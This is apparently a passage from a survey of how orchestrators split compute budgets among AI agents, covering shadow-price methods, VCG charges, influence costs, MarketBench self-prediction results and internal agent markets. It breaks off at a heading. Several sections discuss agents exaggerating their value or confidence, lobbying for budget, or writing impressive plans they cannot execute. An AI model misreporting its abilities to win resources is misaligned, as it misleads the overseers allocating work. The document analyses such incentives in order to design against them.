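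Suppose Quality has to spend 18 units reproducing a difficult fault before it can fix anything, and after that produces 20√(x − 18). If the orchestrator gives Cost 2 units, Growth 8 and Quality 26, the marginal returns are equal but the total is only about 127. If Quality gets nothing and Growth and Cost share the 36 units, the total is about 134. When there are thresholds, equal marginal returns don't guarantee the best split, so the orchestrator also has to check whether each agent's output justifies its whole budget, including the part that produces nothing.

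Wan and colleagues built this check into their system, CLEAR. A small model estimates each problem's threshold from its text, and the system searches for a shadow price at which demand for tokens matches the budget. A problem gets no tokens if its expected value is less than that price multiplied by the number of tokens it would receive. When tokens were scarce, CLEAR's accuracy was up to three times that of an equal split. The largest gain occurred where an equal split does especially badly because it leaves many problems short of their thresholds.

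The price method is less reliable for three departments than for thousands of small problems. In the example, Quality would use 36 units at a price just below 2.36 and none at a price just above it. Total demand therefore drops from 58.5 units to 22.5, and no price makes it equal 36. Among thousands of problems, one such drop hardly matters. With three agents, the orchestrator should compare the totals with and without Quality.

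Concentrating a budget can work much better than splitting it evenly when a component needs a minimum share before it improves. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) describes tuning the program around a model that carries out household tasks in a text game. The untuned agent succeeded on about 64% of tasks. Splitting the tuning budget among four components raised the success rate only to 65.7%, which could be chance. Putting half the budget into the most promising component raised it to 76.1%, but putting all of it there gave 72.4%. The authors describe the size of the gain as noisy, and the same concentration brought no clear gain on a second benchmark.

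The curve can also show how many agents to run. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured how an agent improved over a long session on a packing puzzle and found a turning point at 38 million tokens. It predicted from this that three parallel sessions would make the best use of 100 million tokens. Three sessions did best of the six numbers tested, which ranged from one to ten. With much smaller budgets, a single session was better.

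### ZEBRA: estimating the curves with a language model

In practice, an orchestrator rarely has the curves. It can find a good split by trial, as a language model does in *AgentTTS* (2025), train a predictor, as Wan and colleagues did, or get estimates from the agents themselves. In *ZEBRA*, Hamri and Talgam-Cohen (2026) tested a quicker method, in which a language model estimates the curves just before the work begins and an ordinary program calculates the budgets.

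Their team of agents solves programming problems in four phases: it plans, breaks the problem into parts, writes the code and refines it. For each phase, the controlling model estimates the number of tokens needed to reach about half of the phase's potential quality, the number needed to reach about 90%, and the highest quality the phase can achieve. ZEBRA fits these to the curve

f(x) = a(1 − e^(−bx))

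where x is the phase's budget, a is the highest quality and b measures how quickly the phase approaches it. Each token estimate implies a value of b, and ZEBRA takes the geometric mean of the two. For example, if a phase needs 1,000 tokens for half its quality and 4,000 for 90%, the values are 0.69 and 0.58 per thousand tokens, and the mean is 0.63.

Dividing the budget is then a version of the *knapsack problem*, in which a bag of limited capacity must be filled with the most value. ZEBRA solves it with a shadow price λ. The first unit of budget given to a phase has a marginal value of ab. If ab is below λ, the phase gets nothing. Otherwise, it gets (1/b) ln(ab/λ). ZEBRA raises λ if these amounts add up to more than the budget and lowers it if they add up to less.

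This version adds up the qualities of the phases. A second version multiplies them, because a failure in one phase can ruin the whole program. It maximises the product of 1 − ae^(−bx) over all phases, so a phase with no budget still contributes a factor of 1 − a. The multiplying version drops phases that the task could do without, rather than those whose first unit of budget achieves little, as the adding version does.

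Hamri and Talgam-Cohen compared both versions of ZEBRA with a model that set the four budgets directly, running each method 15 times on each of 150 programming tasks. At half the team's normal spending, the multiplying version kept 94.4% of the team's unrestricted score and the direct method kept 88.1%. At 80% of normal spending, the better version of ZEBRA kept 98.1% and the direct method kept 94.3%. At half the normal spending, the methods did not clearly differ on easy tasks, but on tasks of medium difficulty the success rate was 62.7% with ZEBRA and 52.7% with the direct method.

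The direct method did worse because it gave refinement about half the budget whether the task was easy or hard. ZEBRA gave refinement 30 to 45% on easy tasks and 60 to 66% on harder ones. When the model received ZEBRA's curves but had to work out the split without the solver, it did no better than when it set the budgets directly. This suggests that orchestrators should leave the arithmetic to an ordinary program.

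Two other comparisons make the result less impressive. One simple rule gave each phase the share it had used in earlier runs without a budget. It matched the adding version of ZEBRA and came within about one percentage point of the multiplying version, so a company that runs the same kind of task repeatedly can get most of the benefit from its own records. On a set of questions that require combining several facts, ZEBRA kept 92.4% of the score achieved without a budget and the direct method kept 82.9%, but an equal split did as well as ZEBRA.

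The main results also leave out the cost of estimating the curves, which was about a third of the budget when the team had half its normal spending. When the researchers deducted this cost from the budget, ZEBRA still did better than the direct method at 80% of normal spending, but at half it no longer had a clear advantage on the factual questions. These tasks cost only one or two cents each. The estimate costs roughly the same for any task, so its cost should matter much less for work that costs several dollars, provided a model can predict that work equally well.

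### Budgets for whole teams

Other systems take the budget as a limit and choose a team that fits within it. *BAMAS* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) does this in two steps. An optimisation program picks the models, always preferring one stronger model to any number of weaker ones, and then a policy trained on past runs chooses how they work together. On a set of programming problems, BAMAS solved 82.6%, while MetaGPT, which has fixed roles modelled on a software company, solved 82.2% at seven times the cost. Much of such a saving can come from using fewer agents. On school mathematics problems, BAMAS got 95.3% right for only about 12% less money than two copies of the stronger model working in sequence, which got 95.1%.

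Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *MeterRouter*, tested BAMAS with other models and found that its preference for stronger models can fail. BAMAS mostly picked the most expensive of their three models, which answered 53% of questions correctly when working alone, while the middle-priced one answered 62.5% for less than half the money. MeterRouter learns by trial which model suits which role. After adding each agent, it checks what that agent actually cost and decides whether to add another, which model the new agent should use, and which earlier agents' work it should read.

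| System | Correct answers | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| MeterRouter | 66.72% | $2.56 |
| MasRouter | 66.80% | $14.15 |
| BAMAS | 56.15% | $4.93 |

MeterRouter stayed within its budget on at least 99.98% of questions. On hard mathematics, a tenfold increase in the budget raised the average team from 1.2 agents to 3.1. On general knowledge, MeterRouter kept the team small and spent the extra money on a more expensive model. The larger budget improved results on medium and hard mathematics problems but made little difference on easy ones. These results depend on training with questions that have known answers. When Xu and colleagues removed the stage that teaches MeterRouter to choose models, it picked them at random and accuracy fell to 57%.

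*Self-Resource Allocation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied whether a model can organise a team without such training. The models assigned tasks in a simulated kitchen but did not set budgets. A team of six cooks completed 98 orders for $27.10 when Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose every action, and 77 orders for $15.90 when Claude wrote only a general plan and a cheaper model controlled each cook.

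Amayuelas and colleagues prefer the plan because it produced 4.8 orders per dollar, compared with 3.6 under full control. Those are averages, but an owner's choice depends on the extra orders and their extra cost. Full control brought 21 more orders for another $11.20, or about 1.9 per extra dollar, so it is the better choice if an order is worth more than about 53 cents. The study also found that the planning model struggled to judge each worker's ability by watching it. Efficiency rose markedly when the researchers told the planner each worker's success rate.

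### What firms do with their own money

Economists have studied the same problem in companies with several divisions. In such an *internal capital market*, headquarters collects the money and decides which divisions may invest it. Jeremy Stein argued in a 1997 article that headquarters can create value even if it cannot raise more money from outside, because it can take cash from one division and give it to another with better projects. Stein calls this picking winners. A bank that lends to each division separately cannot do this. Headquarters only needs to rank the projects correctly, and Stein argues that it may do this best when it oversees a small number of similar projects.

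Later research found that headquarters often ranks badly or ignores its own ranking. In *The Cost of Diversity* (2000), Raghuram Rajan, Henri Servaes and Luigi Zingales studied diversified American firms from 1980 to 1993. They found that firms misallocated more investment when their divisions' opportunities differed more. Weak divisions commonly get too much and strong ones too little. David Scharfstein and Stein offered an explanation in the same year. Managers of weak divisions lose little by lobbying, because their time would otherwise produce little. The chief executive has to keep them content and finds it easier to give them a larger investment budget than a larger salary.

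The evidence is disputed. Judith Chevalier looked at pairs of firms before they merged and found similar investment patterns, even though they could not yet have been subsidising each other. Some of the apparent favouritism may therefore reflect the kinds of firms that merge. Investment opportunities are also hard to measure from outside a firm.

Scharfstein and Stein's explanation applies only partly to AI agents. An orchestrator doesn't have to keep Cost content or stop it from leaving for another company, and it can cut Cost's budget without negotiating. It may still spread compute evenly because it cannot tell the agents apart, though an even split lost only 4% in the example with 10√x and 20√x. On the factual questions in Hamri and Talgam-Cohen's experiment, the controlling model split the budget unevenly when an equal split would have done better, giving 67% to a quick first answer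 and 11% to combining the evidence.

Stein's argument that headquarters does best with a few similar projects fits the evidence on AI agents fairly well. Sixteen versions of the Growth agent do the same job, so an orchestrator can rank them on one number. To compare Growth with Quality, it has to put new users and repaired defects on a common scale. It also has to predict what each agent would do with another unit of budget, and the agents may have better information about that than the orchestrator does.

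## Budgets set by what agents say they can do

An orchestrator that can't estimate what an agent would do with more compute can ask the agent. But an agent scored on its own output benefits from any extra compute it gets, while the agents that go without are worse off. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) analyses this problem in a firm whose head makes decisions using reports from largely independent units. The best report for the firm may not be the best for the unit that sends it, so a unit's manager can gain by lying. Groves showed that the head can remove this gain with the right rule for paying or charging the units.

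Suppose the invoicing company has two spare blocks of compute, and each agent knows what the blocks would be worth to it (all figures are illustrative).

| Agent | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | 60 | 30 |
| Quality | 50 | 40 |
| Cost | 45 | 10 |

The best allocation gives one block each to Growth and Quality, for a total value of 110. If the blocks are free, Cost can claim that its first block is worth 70 and get the block that would have gone to Quality. Cost gains 45, but the total falls to 105.

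### Charging agents for what others lose

The *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* (VCG) rule is named after three economists who published its main ideas between 1961 and 1973. The orchestrator chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value. It then reduces each winner's score by the amount that the winner's participation reduces the value going to the other agents.

Without Growth, the blocks would go to Quality and Cost, which would get a total of 95 from them. With Growth, the other agents get only Quality's 50, so Growth is charged the difference, 45. Without Quality, the other agents would get 105. With Quality, they get only Growth's 60, so Quality is also charged 45. After these charges, Growth gains 15 and Quality gains 5.

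If Cost claims 70 for its first block, it wins that block. The others would have got 110 without Cost and now get 60, so the orchestrator charges Cost 50 for a block worth 45, and Cost loses 5. Growth can't gain by exaggerating either. If it claims 55 for its second block, it wins both blocks and pays 95 for compute worth 90. Understating doesn't help, because the charge for a given allocation depends only on the other agents' reports. If Growth claimed only 46 for its first block, it would still pay 45, and if it claimed 44, it would lose the block.

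The general proof starts from an agent's net score, which is its own true value, plus the value the others report for what they receive, minus an amount that its report can't affect. The orchestrator picks the allocation with the highest total reported value. If the agent reports truthfully, this allocation also gives the agent its highest net score, so no other report can do better, whatever the others report. When every agent is truthful, the net score equals the difference reward. Growth scores 15, because the total is 110 with Growth and 95 without it.

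*Incentives in a Divisionalized Firm* (Groves and Loeb, 1979) applied the idea to companies with several divisions. Headquarters acts as if every report were true. It evaluates each manager on the division's own profit and, if the division's report changed the decision, subtracts the reported effect of that change on the other divisions' profits.

Groves and Loeb offer this as an alternative to profit sharing, where every manager's evaluation depends on the firm's total. *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard* explains that profit sharing makes honesty the best choice only when the others are honest too. Suppose Cost overestimates the value of its first block at 52 and would get the block instead of Quality. If the company scores everyone on the total, Quality should claim 55, because winning the block raises the total from 105 back to 110. Under VCG, Quality would have to pay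 52 for a block worth 50, so it still does best by reporting 50.

### What the proof assumes

Above all, the proof assumes that agents take the charge into account. If the company trains Cost only to find savings, a charge of 50 in a separate account does not affect what Cost does. The company has to subtract the charge from the score it uses to train or select agents. A prompt that describes the charge may also work, but only if the model acts on it.

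In *Cost-Effective Communication*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues train agents that bid for the right to send messages to the group, and they subtract each agent's VCG charge from its reward. However, the reward also includes the whole team's progress, which the proof does not allow. Suppose the invoicing company scored Quality on the team's total and also charged it 45. Quality would score 65 if it won a block, but 105 if it didn't bid and Cost won the block instead. The charge should be subtracted from a score for the agent's own value, because a team score already includes the agent's effect on others.

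An organisation may not need the rule. *Asymmetric Information, Incentives and Intrafirm Resource Allocation* criticises earlier theories for giving managers no reason to care how much they receive. Managers who don't care have no incentive to lie, so headquarters can simply ask them. The same may be true of a language model that nobody has trained or selected to win compute.

The proof also assumes that each agent knows what a block is worth to it, and that this value doesn't depend on what the other agents know or receive. Groves's units affect one another only through the head's decisions. Growth and Quality are more closely connected, because repairs to the program are worth more when it has more customers. The two agents could report values for combinations, such as a block for each, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of agents.

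Truthful reports also don't correct a bad metric. If Growth's 60 comes from free accounts that will never pay, VCG will still give Growth the block, because Growth truthfully reported the highest value. Agents also have to report their values in a common unit.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *IEMAS*, use VCG to match clients' requests with agents that belong to different owners. They note that VCG's guarantee depends on finding the exact best allocation, and that the clients' payments may not equal what the agents receive. This mismatch matters less inside one company, because scores don't have to balance. Groves likewise allows compensation to be a "success indicator" rather than money.

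Liu and colleagues calculate agents' costs from the tokens they use and assume that these costs are honest, which leaves only the clients' valuations open to misreporting. An orchestrator can likewise use measurements in place of agents' reports wherever it has them. VCG also assumes that agents do not collude or use false identities.

### Lobbying for a budget

Agents can try to influence the orchestrator with arguments as well as numbers. The economists Milgrom and Roberts (1990) use the term *influence costs* for the losses that arise when members of an organisation try to sway its decisions for their own benefit. These include the effort spent on persuasion, the bad decisions that result when it succeeds, and the losses caused by the organisation's attempts to control it.

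Milgrom and Roberts trace the problem to central authority itself. A manager with the power to make useful changes can also make harmful ones, and some people will benefit from the harmful ones and lobby for them. The organisation can tolerate the lobbying or restrict the manager's power, which also prevents some useful changes. Milgrom (1987), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities and Efficient Organization Design*, recommends limiting managers' discretion mainly where a decision matters a great deal to the people affected but little to the organisation.

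Lobbying by language-model agents would itself use compute. Suppose Growth, Quality and Cost each use 2 of the company's 36 weekly units to write arguments for a larger budget, which leaves 30 for useful work. If returns follow the earlier curves, 10√x for Cost and 20√x for each of the others, the best split of those 30 units produces about 164, while a permanent equal split of all 36 produces about 173. The company would therefore do better with a rule that ignores the agents' arguments, even if lobbying led the orchestrator to the best split. Powell similarly argues in *An Influence-cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries* that rigid practices which look inefficient can be the best response to lobbying.

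An orchestrator could also accept only a few numbers from each agent, though it would then miss useful facts that the numbers don't capture. Scoring agents less on their own output would reduce their incentive to lobby, but could also weaken their incentive to work. *Resource Allocation and Firm Scope* (2006) describes a similar trade-off in mergers, where combining two firms makes it easier to move resources between them but weakens incentives for effort.

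### MarketBench: do agents know what they can do?

A rule that rewards honesty is little use if agents don't know what they can do. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) tested how well six models could predict their own performance on 93 software-engineering tasks. Each task was a real problem from an open-source Python project, with tests to show whether the model had fixed it. Before attempting a task, the model read the problem and estimated its probability of success and its total token use. Fradkin and Krishnan compared these estimates with results from runs in which the models could edit files, run tests and revise their work.

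| Model | Average stated chance | Actual success | Estimated tokens | Actual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

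The models' success rates were within about 5 percentage points of each other, but their stated chances of success differed by more than 30 points. An orchestrator that relied on these statements would rate Gemini far above GPT-5.2, although both solved the same share of tasks.

Fradkin and Krishnan also used the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better. The two Claude models scored better than a forecast that gave every task the average success rate, and the other four models scored worse.

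Every model underestimated its token use. The median estimate was 19% of actual use according to the paper's appendix, and 20% according to the researchers' post about the study, *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*. The paper's main text gives 2%, which is probably a mistake, since the post gives that figure for Gemini alone. Even at 20%, an orchestrator that set budgets from these estimates would often stop agents long before they finished.

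### From estimates to bids

Fradkin and Krishnan used the estimates to calculate bids for a simulated auction. A model that wins a task receives a payment if it succeeds and pays a $2 penalty if it fails. The bid is the lowest payment at which it would expect to break even:

bid = [token cost + $2 × (1 − p)] / p

where p is the stated probability of success. Suppose a task costs 10 cents in tokens. A model that gives itself a 90% chance bids about 33 cents, while one that gives itself 60% bids $1.50.

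Each model bid alone against a random reserve price between $0 and $1. It won the task if its bid was below the reserve, and it earned the reserve price if it then succeeded. Because the bid affects only whether the model wins, not the payment, a model can't gain by bidding above or below its true break-even price.

| Model | Auctions won | Profit per task | Profit with full information |
|---|---|---|---|
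| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.2% | $0.080 | $0.260 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.3% | $0.064 | $0.288 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 84.6% | $0.303 | $0.391 |
| GPT-5-mini | 21.6% | $0.050 | $0.375 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.4% | $0.006 | $0.385 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 5.3% | $0.007 | $0.227 |

The full-information benchmark is the profit a model would make if it bid only on tasks it can solve. GPT-5.2 made less than 2% of its benchmark profit, and Gemini made 77% of its own.

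The formula greatly magnifies differences in confidence. A model that gives itself less than a two-thirds chance of success has to bid more than $1 even if its tokens are free, so it can never win. GPT-5.2's average confidence was below two-thirds, and it won only when it was unusually confident. At Gemini's average of 93%, the penalty adds only about 15 cents to the bid. If both models had stated their actual success rate of 80.6%, the penalty would have added about 48 cents to each bid. A smaller penalty would have narrowed the gap in win rates. Fradkin and Krishnan did not report results for a full range of reserve prices or payment rules.

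The models only estimated their chances of success and their costs, and the researchers calculated the bids, so this part of MarketBench tests self-knowledge rather than strategic lying. The low profits show how much poor self-knowledge alone can reduce earnings, even under a rule that gives agents no reason to lie.

### Showing models their own records

Fradkin and Krishnan then gave each model a summary of its performance on the other tasks before asking for new estimates. The summary included the model's success rate, its usual over- or underconfidence, and how much it tended to underestimate its token use. When enough tasks came from the same software project, the summary also included the model's record on that project.

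With the summaries, the average stated chance of success rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual success rate of 79.0%. The average Brier score improved from 0.184 to 0.169, and the median token estimate rose from 19% to 25% of actual use. But profit barely changed, falling from 8.5 to 8.2 cents per task.

The result makes sense because an agent can be well calibrated without being able to tell which tasks it will fail. Suppose an agent solves four tasks in five and says "80%" every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but the orchestrator learns nothing about which task it will fail, and could have calculated the 80% from its own records. To improve an allocation, an agent has to tell the orchestrator something new, and a summary of past results mostly gives it information it already has.

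### Routing real work

In a separate experiment, six models submitted their own bids for 50 of the tasks. Each bid included an asking price and a probability of success. The orchestrator assigned tasks by a score that rose with the stated probability and fell with the asking price, the expected cost and a penalty for failure. A model could submit one solution without running tests, and if it failed, a different model could try. This was not a VCG auction, because the scoring model treated a successful worker as receiving its own asking price. A worker could therefore gain by asking for more than its costs.

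| Arrangement | Tasks solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Market, original run | 29 |
| Market, repeated run | 23 |
| Market, models shown their records | 28 |
| Central model assigns tasks | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 24 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, with better tools | 37 |

The original market solved five more tasks than GPT-5.2 alone, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. When Fradkin and Krishnan reran the market under nominally the same conditions, it solved six fewer. They attribute the drop mainly to Gemini, whose overconfident bids won tasks that other models might have done better.

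In a matched comparison, the team solved 27 tasks when one call to GPT-5.2-pro assigned them, compared with 23 in the repeated market. Fradkin and Krishnan conclude that the market's original lead probably came from using several models rather than from the bidding. The stricter instructions that showed models their records may have helped, but the difference between 28 and 23 is within the variation between two runs of the same market.

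The market used more tokens than GPT-5.2 working alone (about 5.8 million compared with 4.4 million), partly because several models inspected each task before bidding. Better tools made a larger difference than any method of assigning work. In another test, GPT-5.2 solved 35 tasks with different software and a longer time limit, but it used 321 million tokens, about 55 times as many as the market. If extra compute means this many more tokens, choosing which tasks get it could be very valuable, provided the agents or the orchestrator can tell which ones need it.

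### Bidding with a plan

An orchestrator can ask an agent how it would do the work and judge the answer. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this called SALE. Four Qwen3 models, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, each write a short plan for a task. SALE estimates each plan's cost from its length and the model's price per token. Longer plans tend to lead to longer runs and more failures.

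It estimates a plan's value partly from scores out of five given by all four models, including the one that wrote the plan, and partly from how unpredictable the plan's wording is. Earlier research links that unpredictability to how much information the wording contains. The weights come from a set of training tasks. The plan with the lowest cost minus value wins provisionally, but any cheaper model can then use winning and losing plans from similar past tasks to submit a better one. The final winner carries out its plan.

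Alazraki and colleagues tested SALE on web research and coding tasks that take people from a few seconds to an hour. On the easiest tasks, the smallest model was about 90% as accurate as the largest. On the hardest, it was only 25% as accurate in research and 17% as accurate in coding. Using the smallest model for everything would therefore save money but greatly reduce accuracy.

| System | Research accuracy | Research price | Coding accuracy | Coding price |
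|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model alone | 63.8% | $0.36 | 58.4% | $0.36 |
| CARROT | 61.3% | $0.28 | 57.1% | $0.31 |
| FrugalGPT | 61.0% | $0.51 | 50.4% | $0.57 |
| SALE without revised plans | 66.4% | $0.24 | 59.9% | $0.27 |
| SALE | 67.3% | $0.21 | 61.1% | $0.27 |

CARROT predicts each model's accuracy and cost from the task description. FrugalGPT runs one model after another until a checking program accepts an answer. SALE was more accurate than the largest model and 35% cheaper on average, and it gave that model 52% less of the work. SALE's auction used less than 1% of the total compute. Prices are per million tokens.

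SALE can beat its best model because the models fail on different tasks. The largest model sometimes answered from memory when it should have used a search tool, or skipped a basic check. These habits often showed in its plan, so the other models could give the plan a lower score before the largest model used any compute. SALE therefore gets more information from a plan than from a bare claim of 90%. As the store of old plans grew, the smallest model's cumulative share of research tasks also rose, from 3.7% to 11.1%.

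The main results come from models much smaller than the leading ones, although Alazraki and colleagues report preliminary tests with other model families. SALE also has no charge to discourage exaggeration, so a model trained to win its auctions might learn to write short, impressive plans that it couldn't carry out. Fradkin and Krishnan don't count SALE as a true market, because its agents don't set prices based on their own chances of success and costs. This is an advantage for an orchestrator whose agents judge their own abilities poorly.

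### Can agents learn to predict their own success?

The MarketBench models date from 2025, so newer models may have different error rates. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) also found overconfidence in agents' estimates of their chances of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made before the work tended to distinguish successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, although the difference was not always statistically significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs produced the best calibration, so an orchestrator may get a better answer by asking what could go wrong than by asking whether the work will succeed.

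Training may help more than prompting. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026) describes training an agent to estimate at each step whether it will eventually complete the task. The agent already attempts each task several times during reinforcement learning, so the results provide the training data without extra runs. The paper reports that this can turn a weak agent's confidence into a reliable early signal across several environments. An orchestrator could use such a signal to stop a failing run, as well as to choose which agent should start a task.

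Even an accurate probability of success doesn't give the marginal value of compute. Fradkin and Krishnan suggest that agents should eventually bid with a schedule of their chance of success at each budget. No agent in their experiments produced such a schedule, and the agents' poor token estimates suggest that doing so would be difficult. Fradkin and Krishnan also suggest weighting bids by the accuracy of each agent's past estimates.

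Competition for compute can also undermine training for accuracy. Suppose a company uses the Brier score to grade an agent's forecasts. An agent that believes it has a 60% chance of success expects a penalty of 0.24 if it says so and 0.33 if it claims 90%, so honesty is better by 0.09 if the forecast has no other effect. But if claiming 90% also wins the agent compute that improves its score by more than 0.09, training will teach it to exaggerate, unless the company also deducts points for the compute.

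## Internal markets in which agents earn their budgets

In an *internal market*, agents trade with one another, whereas in the methods described so far an orchestrator decides how much each agent gets. Each agent holds a balance of credits, which it spends to win work or compute. It earns credits when another agent or the company pays for what it has done. Because its budget grows or shrinks with what others pay for its work, nobody has to measure its contribution.

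### The bucket brigade and the Hayek machine

The computer scientist John Holland described an early version, the *bucket brigade*, in 1985. His agents were simple rules of the form "if the situation looks like this, do that". Rules that matched the current situation bid for the right to act. The highest bidder acted and paid its bid to the rule that had acted just before it, so money moved back along the line of rules like buckets passed from hand to hand at a fire.

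Suppose the invoicing company builds a new feature in three steps (all figures are illustrative). A designer bids 2 credits for the job, a coder bids 5 for the finished design, and a tester bids 8 for the finished code. No agent comes before the designer, so it pays the house, which here is the company's own account. The company pays 10 for the finished job.

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
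| Designer | 2 to the company | 5 from the coder | 3 |
| Coder | 5 to the designer | 8 from the tester | 3 |
| Tester | 8 to the coder | 10 from the company | 2 |

The company judges only the finished job, yet the designer still earns something, because its design was worth 5 to the coder. Holmström's theorem assumes that only the team's total output is visible, and that premise doesn't hold here because every handover has a price. But the price is only as good as the buyer's judgment. If the coder can't tell a good design from a bad one, it will pay the same for both.

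The profits don't measure contributions either. If a second coder offered 7 for the design, the designer's profit would rise to 5 and the winning coder's would fall to 1, although nobody's work had changed.

In 1988, Mark Miller and Eric Drexler extended the idea to computing resources. In their *agoric systems*, named after the Greek word for a marketplace, programs pay each other for services and pay for processor time and storage. This separates what an agent has earned from what it uses. Support, the agent that clears its inbox with 4 units of compute, could build up a large balance and still have no reason to buy a fifth unit. A rule that rewarded high average returns would have given it the fifth unit anyway. But in a market, an agent with a valuable project and an empty balance can't buy the compute to show that the project is valuable.

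Eric Baum's *Hayek machine*, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, added new agents to the market and removed those that went broke. In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), Baum claims that the market's prices come to estimate the future reward from using each agent. He says they also ensure that the agent with the highest estimate is selected, and that a new agent enters only if it is worth more than its direct competitors. The machine learned to solve puzzles about rearranging stacks of blocks. In *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (1999), Baum reports that these puzzles were more complex than any that earlier learning algorithms had solved.

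### When only one agent bids

In the example, something has to stop the tester from offering less than 8. If no other agent wants the code, the tester can offer 0.1 and still win. It then makes a profit of 9.9, and the coder, which paid 5 for the design, loses 4.9. After a few such jobs, the coder either runs out of credits or learns to offer less than 0.1 for a design. The designer can't cover its compute with that, so it stops bidding. The company then gets no feature, even though it would pay 10 for one.

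The tester would earn more in the long run by paying enough to keep the other two in business. But an agent that maximises its profit on each job separately has no reason to do so. Sole bidders are common because a company often has only one agent for each role.

### Identical copies of every agent

Several researchers had refined the bucket brigade by 2001, but according to *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020), nobody had proved that its trades lead to the best overall result. The paper proves that trades do so in a market that sells each job by *second-price auction*, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. This is the VCG rule for a single item.

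A job is worth what an agent can earn from it directly, plus what the next agent will pay for it, minus the agent's own costs. Suppose designing, coding and testing each use compute worth 1 credit. The finished job earns 10 credits, so the code is worth 9 to a tester. A coder can sell the code for 9, so the design is worth 8 to the coder, and the job is worth 7 to a designer. If every agent bids what the job is worth to it, assuming the best agents will do the remaining steps, the highest bidder is always the best agent to act next.

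Chang and colleagues proved that these bids form a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its bid while the others keep theirs. This is a weaker result than for an ordinary second-price auction, where bidding honestly is an agent's best choice whatever the others do. It is weaker because the value of a job here depends on what later agents bid.

A gap between the two highest bids causes problems. Suppose two testers bid 9 and 6 for the code, so the winner pays 6. If the coder receives only 6, it will undervalue designs, and the designer will lose out too. If the coder instead receives the winning bid of 9, the company has to add 3 credits. The winner could then bid 100 and still pay only 6, which would lead the coder to value designs at 99 and create a bubble.

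Chang and colleagues solve this by running at least two identical copies of every agent. Two copies of the best tester both bid 9, so the winner pays 9, the coder receives 9, and no credits appear or disappear. However, the copies make no profit, since the winning tester spends 9 on the code and 1 on compute and receives 10. The coder and the designer also break even, and the company keeps the remaining 7 credits. Two interchangeable copies of Growth had a difference reward of zero for the same reason.

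Copies also make it harder for a bad agent to keep a job by bidding far more than the job is worth to it. Suppose a job is worth 1 to one agent and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins and pays nothing. The second could win only by paying 100, so neither gains by changing its bid. Agents that learn by trial and error can get stuck like this, but copies make it less likely because they value the job similarly and compete with the winner.

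Chang and colleagues tested the idea on small simulated tasks. In one, the agents had to move along a row of positions to reach a reward at the far end. Only markets with copies learned the best route. In another, the market adapted faster than a single learner when the researchers changed which goal earned a reward. These agents were small neural networks choosing among fixed actions, so the experiments are weak evidence about language models.

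### Similar agents instead of identical ones

Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) object in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* that independent owners would have little reason to join a market that pays them nothing, and that no owner would copy its own agent only to compete away its profit. This matters less inside one company, which owns every copy and can make them all bid. But if zero profits keep every agent's balance flat, the company can't tell from the balances which agents deserve a larger budget.

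Gemp and colleagues studied *imperfect competition*, in which several agents can do the same job but differ in cost or skill. They compared three auctions. The table shows the outcome of each if two testers bid 8 and 6 for the coder's work.

| Auction | Tester pays | Coder receives | Company adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Second-price | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Credit-conserving second-price | 6 | 6 | 0 |

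In practice, agents would bid differently in different auctions. An agent that bids its full value in a first-price auction earns nothing if it wins, so it has to *shade* its bid, or offer less than the job is worth to it.

The researchers first simulated translators that buy a document, translate it and sell it on until it reaches the right language, which earns a final reward of $1. Translating from French to English cost $0.50 directly but only $0.02 through Spanish. With one translator for each pair of languages, the first-price market collapsed, as it did with the sole tester. Translators early in the chain couldn't cover their costs and left, which turned other buyers into sole bidders. The credit-conserving auction also failed. The ordinary second-price auction needed large subsidies, such as $0.88 for a single handover.

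The cheap route returned when each pair had several translators with slightly different costs. The result still depended on how the agents learned to bid when there were two rivals, but all the learning methods worked with four. Gemp and colleagues chose the first-price auction for their later experiments because it needs no subsidy and gives the seller the whole winning bid.

A small neural network attached to each agent sets these bids by learning what a job is worth and what fraction of that value to bid. The language models don't set the bids themselves, partly because MarketBench had shown that models judge their own costs and chances of success badly. *Mirror descent*, the best method in the researchers' retrieval tests, lowers the fraction after a win and raises it after a loss.

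PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, did much worse there. It compares each profit with the agent's average past profit. As rivals raised their bids and margins shrank, even a successful higher bid looked worse than average, so the agents learned to bid too little.

### What the DeepMind market achieved

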